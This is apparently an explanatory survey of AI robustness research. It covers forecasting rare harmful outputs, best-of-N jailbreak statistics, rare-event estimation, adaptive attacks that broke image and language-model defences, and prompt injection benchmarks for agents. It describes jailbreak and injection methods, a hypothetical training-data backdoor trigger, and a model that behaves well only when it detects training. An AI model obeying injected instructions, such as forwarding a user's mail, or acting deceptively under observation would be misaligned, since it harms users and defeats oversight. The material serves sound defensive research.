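A developer who can't run billions of tests can try to extrapolate from a few hundred. Pass or fail results are a poor basis for this, because a query that nearly failed looks the same as one that was never close. Jones and colleagues use a finer measure, the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that one sampled answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query might produce a refusal 999 times and dangerous instructions once.

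Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It is roughly the highest value to expect among n queries. To extrapolate it, the researchers first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the largest of many random draws usually follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the family called Gumbel. For high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score is then close to a straight line:

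log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative. The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test set. Setting the share to 1/n and converting the score back into a probability gives a power law:

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a)

For example, suppose that the fitted line gives a Q of one in a million for 100 queries and one in 10,000 for 1,000 queries. The exponent of ten in the denominator drops from 6 to 4, so it shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For 10,000 queries it is about 2.7, which makes Q about 0.2%. For 100,000 queries Q is about 1.7%. A test on 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures, even though the forecast for 100,000 queries includes one that causes a failure about one time in 60.

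To check such forecasts, the team had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They fitted the line on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes only one run of the model. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel fit.

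The Gumbel fit did better at forecasting what share of queries would exceed a given elicitation probability, such as 50%. There its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, against 3.3 to 4.0 for the bell curve. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many queries can be high even if each query is nearly safe. With 100,000 independent queries that each have a one in 100,000 chance of failure, it is 63%. Forecasts of this chance from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude with the Gumbel fit and by 2.5 with the bell curve.

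These forecasts covered up to about three orders of magnitude more queries than the tests. Jones and colleagues think the method could extend to real deployments with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude. When they used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and the error grew as they extrapolated further.

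A more basic assumption is that the ten highest test scores and the worst query in deployment have the same kind of cause. Suppose someone has poisoned a model's training data so that the model obeys any request containing a string of ten random tokens. If there are 50,000 possible tokens, a random string of that length matches with probability about 10^−47, so none of the test queries will contain it. Their scores reflect how well ordinary wording works on the model, and the line through the top ten gives no information about the string. The forecast may still be accurate for ordinary users, who will never type the string, but it would be useless against the person who planted it or anyone who finds it by searching.

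The ring weakness in KataGo looks like a natural example of good average performance failing to bound the worst case. KataGo's confidence stayed high until just before the capture, so a curve fitted to its mistakes in ordinary games would probably have given little warning of the weakness.

Jones and colleagues state that they did not study changes in where queries come from and that their misuse tests assume attackers who don't adapt to the model. They also point out that directed search can turn up failures so rare that no user would ever meet them, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kind of input or getting stuck. In the nine-round Go experiment, three of the intermediate programs appeared more robust than the final one, but apparently only because their own adversaries had gotten stuck, since the last adversary beat them as well. Forecasting is therefore better for estimating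 harm from ordinary use, and search is better when someone has a reason to look for failures.

### Many attempts at the same request

An attacker can also keep repeating one harmful request until the model complies. A prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse is called a jailbreak, and many jailbreaks work only some of the time. If one attempt succeeds with probability θ, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

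1 − (1 − θ)^N

At θ = 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and almost 100% in 1,000. Estimating this risk by trying each request 100 times and putting the observed success rate into the formula is unreliable for requests that rarely succeed. With θ = 0.3%, there is a 74% chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts. The estimated risk would then be zero, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 95%.

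Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, deal with this by modelling how θ varies between requests. They assume a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the share of requests that the attacker gets through is then approximately

1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

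where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share of requests that still hold out shrinks in proportion to N^(−α), so α alone sets the pace. In the version that worked best in most cases, the researchers measure the share broken after n attempts and extrapolate from there:

share broken after N = 1 − (1 − share broken after n) × (n/N)^α

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, then 40% have not yet succeeded. After 1,000 attempts, that share drops to 40% × 10^(−0.4), or about 16%, so 84% have succeeded.

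The team tested this on 159 harmful requests with three automated attacks, two models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automated judges of success. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. One attack, which only changes letters and capitalisation at random, got GPT-4.1-mini to comply with 92.6% of the requests within 1,000 attempts, according to one judge. The new method had predicted 89.4% and the obvious one 77.2%.

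That crude attack succeeded less often than one of its rivals on a single attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt. A developer who ranks attacks by their success on a single attempt may therefore defend against the wrong one.

The formula assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same attack, so it does not cover an attacker who learns from refusals. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one set of requests under one combination of attack, model and judge, and that the extrapolation may change for a different set. The beta curve also cannot represent a request on which the attack always fails, because N^(−α) goes to zero, which implies that every request eventually succeeds. That matters little for a tenfold increase in N but would matter for a forecast of millions of attempts.

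### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) study how to estimate the probability that a given model produces a certain output on inputs from a precisely specified source, when that probability is too small to measure by random sampling. They call this low probability estimation. They tested it on very small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, with one, two or four layers. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction for the next token.

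The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as random English words or random pieces of Python code. The researchers ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each source to get reference probabilities, and picked tokens that were the model's top output between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of these rare outputs even once.

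One group of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different source that makes the event more common, and then corrects for the switch. If p(x) is the probability of an input under the original source and q(x) its probability under the new one, then

P(event) = average over x drawn from q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, 0 if not]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 draws from the new source produce the event, and each of those 50 inputs was a million times less likely under the original source. The event's estimated probability under the original source is then 50/1,000 × 10^(−6), or one in 20 million. Wu and Hilton build the new source using gradients, which indicate the tokens that raise the target's score. One version adjusts the probability of each token separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can also find combinations of tokens.

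The other group, activation extrapolation, uses a network's activations on ordinary inputs instead of searching for inputs that cause the event. Activations are the intermediate numbers a network computes. The main method records the final activations for each input and splits them into two parts, a and b, that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the parts as independent and combines every a with every b, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic samples that would produce the target token. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

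Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

It is zero for a perfect estimate and punishes estimates that are too low more than estimates that are too high. These are the averages over the eight sources:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
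| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and its random-walk version did best on the largest model, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. None of the methods was precise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate that is too low by a factor of 3.8 or too high by a factor of 11.

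Wu and Hilton call for new methods that do not rely on importance sampling, because it has to find at least one input that causes the event and gives an estimate of zero if the search fails. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a seemingly random string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen string, but the probability that a random input gives it is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Importance sampling would have the same difficulty with a dangerous behaviour whose trigger is well hidden.

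Wu and Hilton also suggest that a developer could use better estimates to train a model, by lowering the estimated probability of a harmful output. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the estimate depends on the bad inputs that the search has found. Training against an estimate based on activations could, in principle, reduce failures that nobody has found, but the recombination method is not accurate enough for that. When Wu and Hilton gave it many more samples, it stopped improving before it matched importance sampling. They attribute this to the assumption that the two parts are independent.

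Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison on the same models and sources. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the known true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. The recombination method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

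Their own method breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. It sets rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on for how close the target token comes to winning, and multiplies the chances of getting from each threshold to the next:

P(event) = P(reach L₁) × P(reach L₂, given L₁) × …

Nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance, multiply to a chance of one in a billion. The method takes these steps among possible activations, so it doesn't need a text that triggers the event. But it needs a fitted description of which activations are normal, and some of its worst underestimates have been traced to errors in the tail of that fit.

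The best method depends on how bad overestimates and underestimates are. When they were about equally bad, the new method did better than the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates were much worse, recombination did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might well prefer it for that reason.

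In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate rare events that come from a model's own random choices instead of its inputs. They alter the weights of a copy of the model so that it produces the event more often, sample from the copy, and correct for the difference. They tested this on models with up to about 2.6 billion weights and on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. This is still importance sampling, so the altered copy has to produce the event. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calculates the average output of simple, very wide networks mathematically, without samples, using substantially less computation than random sampling. So far this works for networks with random weights, before any training.

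In principle, a low enough failure probability would bound the worst case too. Wu and Hilton suggest specifying a source wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability, to catch a model that behaves well only while it finds signs that it is in training. If a source picks 20 tokens at random from a list of 50,000, each sequence has a probability of about 10^(−94), so a proof that the failure probability is lower than that would show that no such sequence causes a failure. The benchmarks above stop at 10^(−9), and the best methods on them often give estimates several times too high or too low.

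## Testing defences against attackers who adapt

Developers can rarely prove that a network has no bad inputs, so the usual evidence for a defence is a failed attack, though a better attack might succeed.

Suppose an attack alters 400 out of 1,000 photographs so that the network mislabels them. The network's worst-case accuracy is then at most 60%, and it could be much lower if the attack missed changes that would cause errors on the other photographs. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, while a proof gives a lower bound. If an algorithm proves that no change within the perturbation budget leads to a wrong label for 250 of the photographs, worst-case accuracy is at least 25%. The true figure is between 25% and 60%, and only better attacks or proofs can narrow that range.

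Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are feasible. In 2019, however, most proof methods worked only on networks designed for them, and checking even a modest ordinary network often took too much computation. A proof also covers only the photographs that the algorithm has checked, so a new photograph needs a new proof. The best defences without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher than the proven robustness of other defences. But attacks give an upper bound on robustness and proofs give a lower bound, so some of the difference may come from weak attacks.

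### Defences that only break the search

Suppose a developer rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest tenth before the network receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. There may be as many bad inputs within the budget as before, but this attack no longer finds them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) call this effect obfuscated gradients in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

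They describe three causes of unusable gradients and a way around each. Rounding and similar operations make the gradient zero or wrong. The attacker can run the real defence to get the network's answer but compute the gradient as if the rounding step had left the image unchanged. Other defences use chance, for example by resizing each image by a random amount, so the gradient differs from one run to the next, and the attacker averages it over many runs. A third group passes the image through so many steps of calculation that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can then search only among images that those steps would leave unchanged, which removes the steps from the calculation.

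Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from a leading 2018 conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against an attacker with full access, and none offered a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the attacks did not reduce the accuracy of either below what its developers had claimed. One of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. That estimate has held up well, since the method's RobustBench figure is only about three points lower.

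One of the broken defences, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 and 0.63 both become six ones and four zeros. The developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack they had built for it, with a budget of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues replaced each hard threshold with a gradual slope when they computed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. That is lower than the accuracy of adversarial training without the encoding, because the network had trained against an attack that was too weak.

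The developers' own results had already ruled out 80%. They had also tried adversarial examples made on a different network, which lowered accuracy to 67%. Every attack gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, so the true figure could not be higher than 67%.

This is one of several warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. A white-box attack should do at least as well as a black-box one, so if it does worse, the gradient is probably misleading. Other signs are that one large step beats many small ones, or that random guessing finds bad inputs that the gradient search misses. And if a network still gets some images right when the attacker may change them without limit, the attack isn't working properly, because the attacker could simply replace each image with a picture of something else.

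Athalye and colleagues argue that slowing attacks down does not make a defence stronger. If fooling one network takes one second and another takes ten, they count the two as equally robust. The developers of the random-resizing defence had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but averaging over the random choices was enough to lower the defended network's accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

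### Adaptive tests that weren't adaptive enough

Almost no developers tested new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got around every one. Many of the developers had tested their defence with an attack that someone else had adapted to an earlier one. The researchers picked the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't show what share of all published defences would fail. They did report every defence they had picked, though, rather than selecting the successes afterwards.

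One of the 13 defences, k-Winners-Take-All, is designed to make the gradient less useful to attackers. In each layer, the network keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are largest, so the output jumps and the gradient is accurate only very close to the current image. With adversarial training added, the developers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 0.16% by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image at each of 100 steps, which smoothed out the jumps. Their attack takes about two million gradient calculations per image, compared with tens or hundreds for an ordinary attack.

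Another defence added random noise to each image and rejected the image as adversarial if the network's scores changed too much. This works against the standard attacks because they leave traces. Projected gradient descent makes the network unusually confident in the wrong class, while attacks that minimise the change to the image stop where a little noise can flip the answer. The developers reported that the defence detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues searched instead for an altered image whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This reduced the detection rate to 17%, and to zero when they also averaged over the noise.

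No single attack would have broken all 13 defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive testing. Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore only a starting point.

### Twelve defences of language models

Research on language models went back to weaker tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) studied 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other text that a model reads while it works for a user. Most developers had tested their defences on a fixed list of known attacks or with a general search not adapted to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

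Each of the new attacks repeatedly generates candidate texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to generate better candidates. One version uses gradients. Another trains a language model to write the candidates by rewarding it for success, and a third has a language model revise the best candidates so far. For each defence, the researchers chose the version they thought most likely to work. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand.

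| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to focus on it | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | above 95% |
| RPO | Adds protective wording found by an automated search | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | every case tested |
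| MetaSecAlign | Trains a model that uses tools on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag suspicious text | above 90% each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag suspicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the model again without the user's request and compares its actions | 95% |

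The fixed attacks in a standard benchmark had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and a reported 2% against MetaSecAlign.

Three of the defences train the model on examples of attacks. Nasr and colleagues argue that this has produced meaningful robustness only when the training process searches for new attacks as it goes, as adversarial training does for images. Training on known or weak attacks mostly teaches the model to resist those attacks. For text, a strong search is hard to run during training.

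MELON depends partly on the attacker not knowing about its second run. But the search got past it 76% of the time even with no knowledge of the defence, because some candidates happened to work only in the first run. When the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, the success rate rose to 95%.

As a large group, people were even better at finding attacks than the automated search. On a subset of the tests, the search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A typical person wouldn't necessarily beat the search, but a developer who had relied on the search alone would have overestimated some of the defences.

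Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to make it fail. Their search also received the detectors' confidence scores, which a real service could hide from attackers. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

### When the recogniser moves second

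In all of these tests, the defender commits to a design and the attacker then looks for a way around it. People who want to hide from face recognition can be in the defender's position. Evtimov (2021), in *Disrupting Machine Learning*, starts from the idea that the same weaknesses that make a self-driving car misread a sign can also protect people from systems that use their photographs without permission. Fawkes and LowKey are two tools based on this idea. They make small changes to a photograph before the user posts it, which are meant to teach a face recogniser the wrong patterns for that person. A recogniser that a company builds from the altered photographs should then fail to identify the person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a security camera. Fawkes had reached 500,000 downloads by April 2021.

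*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) points out that a user can't change a photograph once a company has copied it, but the company can change its recogniser at any time. The user's alteration therefore has to work against every recogniser that anyone builds while the old photographs still resemble the person.

The researchers tested the tools on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Twenty of the celebrities each served in turn as the user, and the researchers altered all of that person's online photographs. An ordinary recogniser misidentified unprotected people 8% of the time and protected people 55% to 77% of the time, depending on the tool. The researchers then acted as a company that knows about the tools. They used the tools to alter a public set of faces and trained the recogniser to treat altered and unaltered pictures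 of the same person alike. After that, it recognised protected people as well as anyone else. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of altered photographs with almost no false alarms, so using the tools could itself attract attention.

A company that knows nothing about the tools can wait for better recognisers. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially affected only one of the recognisers tested, the one its developers had used to design it. An update in April 2021 made a more recent recogniser fail every time, but it didn't work against MagFace, a method published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey. Switching to a newer tool doesn't help much. When half of a person's photographs had the old Fawkes alterations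 and half had the new ones, the recogniser that the update was meant to fool was wrong only 6% of the time.

Even a perfect tool would come too late for most people. A single unaltered photograph online greatly weakened the protection, and a company can choose to use only pictures from before the tools existed. Evtimov's own scheme, FoggySight, is meant to help people who can't control every picture of themselves. Volunteers contribute decoys, which are photographs of other people altered so that a recogniser matches them closely to the protected person. A search for that person then returns the decoys instead. But a company could also exclude the decoys by using only older pictures.

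These experiments used tidy collections of photographs and protected one person at a time, which may have made the recogniser's task easier than it would be in practice. But they counted only its first guess, and police might be satisfied with a list of 50 candidates. The argument about who moves second doesn't depend on these details. It also favours people who change their appearance in front of the camera, because they can adapt to a recogniser that is already in use. For photographs that people post online, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues think only legislation can protect them.

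### The dispute over progress

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on attacks and defences for language models is not making meaningful progress, because the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Researchers can state exactly when an attack on an image classifier has succeeded, but they have no equally exact definition of a harmful answer. Even people have trouble judging whether bomb-making instructions would work, unless they are experts. It is also unclear which attacks should count, since a model that repeats a harmful passage on request gives the user nothing new.

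Researchers can't search for a language model's worst-case input as they do with images, because they have neither a precise goal nor a limit on the input. They often search instead for text that makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, which is only a rough proxy for a harmful answer. People still devise many of the strongest attacks, so developers can't easily generate them during training.

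Researchers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and some of these judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers that the judge misses. Companies also update their models without notice, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test on the same system. Privacy attacks are also hard to evaluate, because a language model's training data may contain many near-copies of a passage, which makes it hard to say which passages count as members of the training data.

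Rando and colleagues discuss several replies. One is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average but say that worst-case performance has barely improved and that most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than errors in image classification, because a model only has to avoid certain answers in every context. But an attacker can split a harmful request into several harmless-looking questions. They also consider the view that the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. They advise researchers to say whether a paper is about a real security risk or about scientific understanding, and to use narrow, well-defined problems for the second purpose.

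The most important reply in practice is that developers can combine several incomplete defences so that an attacker needs more attempts. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful attempts and a separate filter stops 90% of the rest. Only 1% get through, so an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average instead of 10, and the company may close the account before then. This calculation assumes that the two layers fail independently. An adaptive attacker looks for a text that passes both, and Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined. They still consider detectors useful, within limits, because detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Rando and colleagues also accept that layered systems protect users, but worry that the complexity and secrecy of these systems keep outside researchers from testing them properly.

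Neither paper measures how much more work the extra layers make for an attacker, so a success rate above 90% does not refute this reply. The rule that a slower attack doesn't make a defence stronger makes sense when the attacker has a copy of the network and can search in private. It is less convincing for an online service, where the company can see every attempt and respond. But if the attacker wants dangerous instructions, a single success may be enough, and anyone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, so later attackers don't have to search for one themselves.

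## What chosen inputs mean for the safety of language models and agents

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developer trains it on a huge body of writing to guess the next token, and afterwards it will continue almost any kind of text, including instructions for a bomb. Safety training comes next. In one common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and a second network learns to score answers the way those people would. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to raise

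E[score(x, s)]

where x is a prompt from the developer's collection and s is an answer that the model samples. The collection includes harmful requests, and refusals score well on those, so the model learns to refuse them.

This is an average over prompts that somebody thought to collect. It puts no direct limit on

max over x of P(harmful answer to x)

where x can be any text that a user might send. Refusal usually carries over well to new prompts that resemble the training prompts. But the model can still produce the harmful text. Safety training has only made that text unlikely in the contexts it covered, and an attacker searches for a context that it didn't cover.

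### Weak attacks on text and strong attacks on images

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether safety-trained models stay harmless on inputs built to make them misbehave, a property they call adversarial alignment. They used a simple test of harm: the model fails if it outputs a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The attacker could add up to 30 tokens to the user's message in an otherwise harmless conversation, but couldn't change the marker that opens the model's turn.

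Of the two existing automated attacks tried first, ARCA and GBDA, ARCA was the stronger. When the added tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2, an older model with neither chat nor safety training, 61% on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe, and only 8% on Vicuna, a LLaMA model with safety training. When the added tokens came before the question, it succeeded in only 2% of cases on LLaMA and 6% on Vicuna. Because ARCA can fail even on a model with no safety training, its low success rate on Vicuna may not show that safety training works.

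The researchers therefore tested the attacks themselves on problems known to have a solution. After the word "Barack", GPT-2 almost always continues with "Obama", but if the earlier text opens a bracket just before the name, the model may close the bracket instead. The researchers found rare continuations like this by brute force, trying up to a million short texts in front of a passage from Wikipedia. They then had each attack look for any text that produced the same continuation. ARCA solved 11.1% of these problems and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. Since the attacks miss most of the solutions known to exist, their failure to find a bad input for Vicuna is poor evidence that it has none.

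Attacks through images gave a much clearer result. In a model that accepts pictures, a vision network turns each picture into lists of numbers, which the language model receives in place of tokens. Pixels can change gradually, so projected gradient descent works as it does on an image classifier. Carlini and colleagues started from random noise, set no effective limit on the size of the change, and searched for an image that made the answer begin with a chosen toxic phrase. They succeeded every time on all three open models they tested. One of these, Mini GPT-4, contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged, so the image attack always worked on a network that had mostly resisted the text attacks.

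The attack only had to control the first words of the model's answer, because a model that had begun a harmful answer usually continued it. Safety training seems to have mainly affected whether the model began such an answer.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search could do the same with text. The images didn't prove this, because the numbers a picture produces need not match those of any real token. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) confirmed it with a stronger gradient-guided search over token swaps. The strings this search added to prompts got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests, and some also worked on commercial chatbots whose weights the researchers had never seen. Later attacks, including those in the study of 12 defences, often use text written by people or other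 language models. In February 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated method that generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### Hostile instructions in web pages and emails

In a prompt injection the attacker is a stranger and the user is the victim, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker. Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models that can act, for instance by opening web pages, running code or sending email. An agent that summarises a user's inbox has to read messages from anyone who writes to the user. The user's request and the stranger's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and only the model's training determines which part it obeys. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of an email with a hidden instruction to forward the user's private messages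 to the attacker.

The messages enter through the prompt after training, so differential privacy doesn't protect them, because it covers only training records. A model that had memorized nothing could still forward them. The privacy harm comes from a safety failure, in which the model does something its developer trained it not to do and exposes the user's private files or messages.

In October 2025 Brave, which makes a rival browser, reported this weakness in Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. The agent read screenshots of web pages and could take instructions from text too faint for a person to notice. Such agents often work where the user is already logged in, so a hijacked one may be able to reach the user's email or bank account.

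*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts at such attacks against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read. In nearly all scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition, so participants weren't running out of attacks that worked.

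Participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, information real attackers often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They didn't study attackers who adjust over several turns.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on agents that browse the web. The researchers took screenshots of ten real websites, such as Amazon and the BBC, and placed a pop-up over each. The pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, but its button led to a page or file the attacker controlled. The link was in the page's code and didn't appear in the picture. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed into a fake sign-in form or granted a permission before the defence raised an alarm.

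They tested a computer-use agent, which receives only screenshots, and a browser-use agent, which also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. The fixed attack used the same pop-ups against every defence. In the adaptive attack, a language model received a description of the defence and rewrote the pop-up for up to ten rounds, using the defence's feedback. The figures below show the percentage of runs in which the attack succeeded for four of the defences, and the average across all the defences.

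| Defence | Browser-use, fixed | Browser-use, adaptive | Computer-use, fixed | Computer-use, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| SnapGuard: checks the look and wording of the screenshot | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction: checks each action against the user's task | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD: adds examples of caution to the prompt | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |
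| WARD-2B: a detector trained on attacks | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
| Average of all defences | 81.4 | 92.0 | 78.2 | 91.9 |

Most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pop-ups, so adapting the attack couldn't make them much worse. It made a large difference only against the few that had seemed to work. Several defences had also looked nearly perfect against an older benchmark's pop-ups, which state their malicious aim openly.

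Some of the rise did not come from evading a defence. One detector raised no alarms on the fixed pop-ups, yet the success rate against it rose from 89.3% to 95.6%, presumably because rewriting also made the pop-ups more persuasive. Zhang and colleagues give no adaptive result for an undefended agent, which would be needed to subtract this effect.

They also retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The attack success rate fell to zero, but the retrained detector raised false alarms on 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent. The zero rate appears to have been measured on the fixed set of attack pages, so it doesn't show how the detector would do against a new search for attacks.

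Both agents ran on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The adapted pages also worked on two other small models, with average success rates of 84% to 95%, but larger commercial models may resist them better. The test is also strict on the agents, because many people would click on a pop-up that asks them to confirm that they are human, and the sign-in attack counted as a success as soon as the agent typed anything into the form.

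### Attack rates and bypass times in 2026

Much of the public data on current models comes from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. Other developers report less. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 reported resistance only to known attacks, and only on connectors, which link the model to outside services.

Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition, also built a benchmark with UK AISI and its American counterpart. The benchmark measures the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the figures Anthropic published in July. Anthropic added newer models in the autumn.

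| Model | Success within 15 attempts (%) | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2 | Autumn 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8 | July 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | July 2026 |
| Muse Spark | 16.5 | July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1 | Autumn 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0 | Autumn 2026 |

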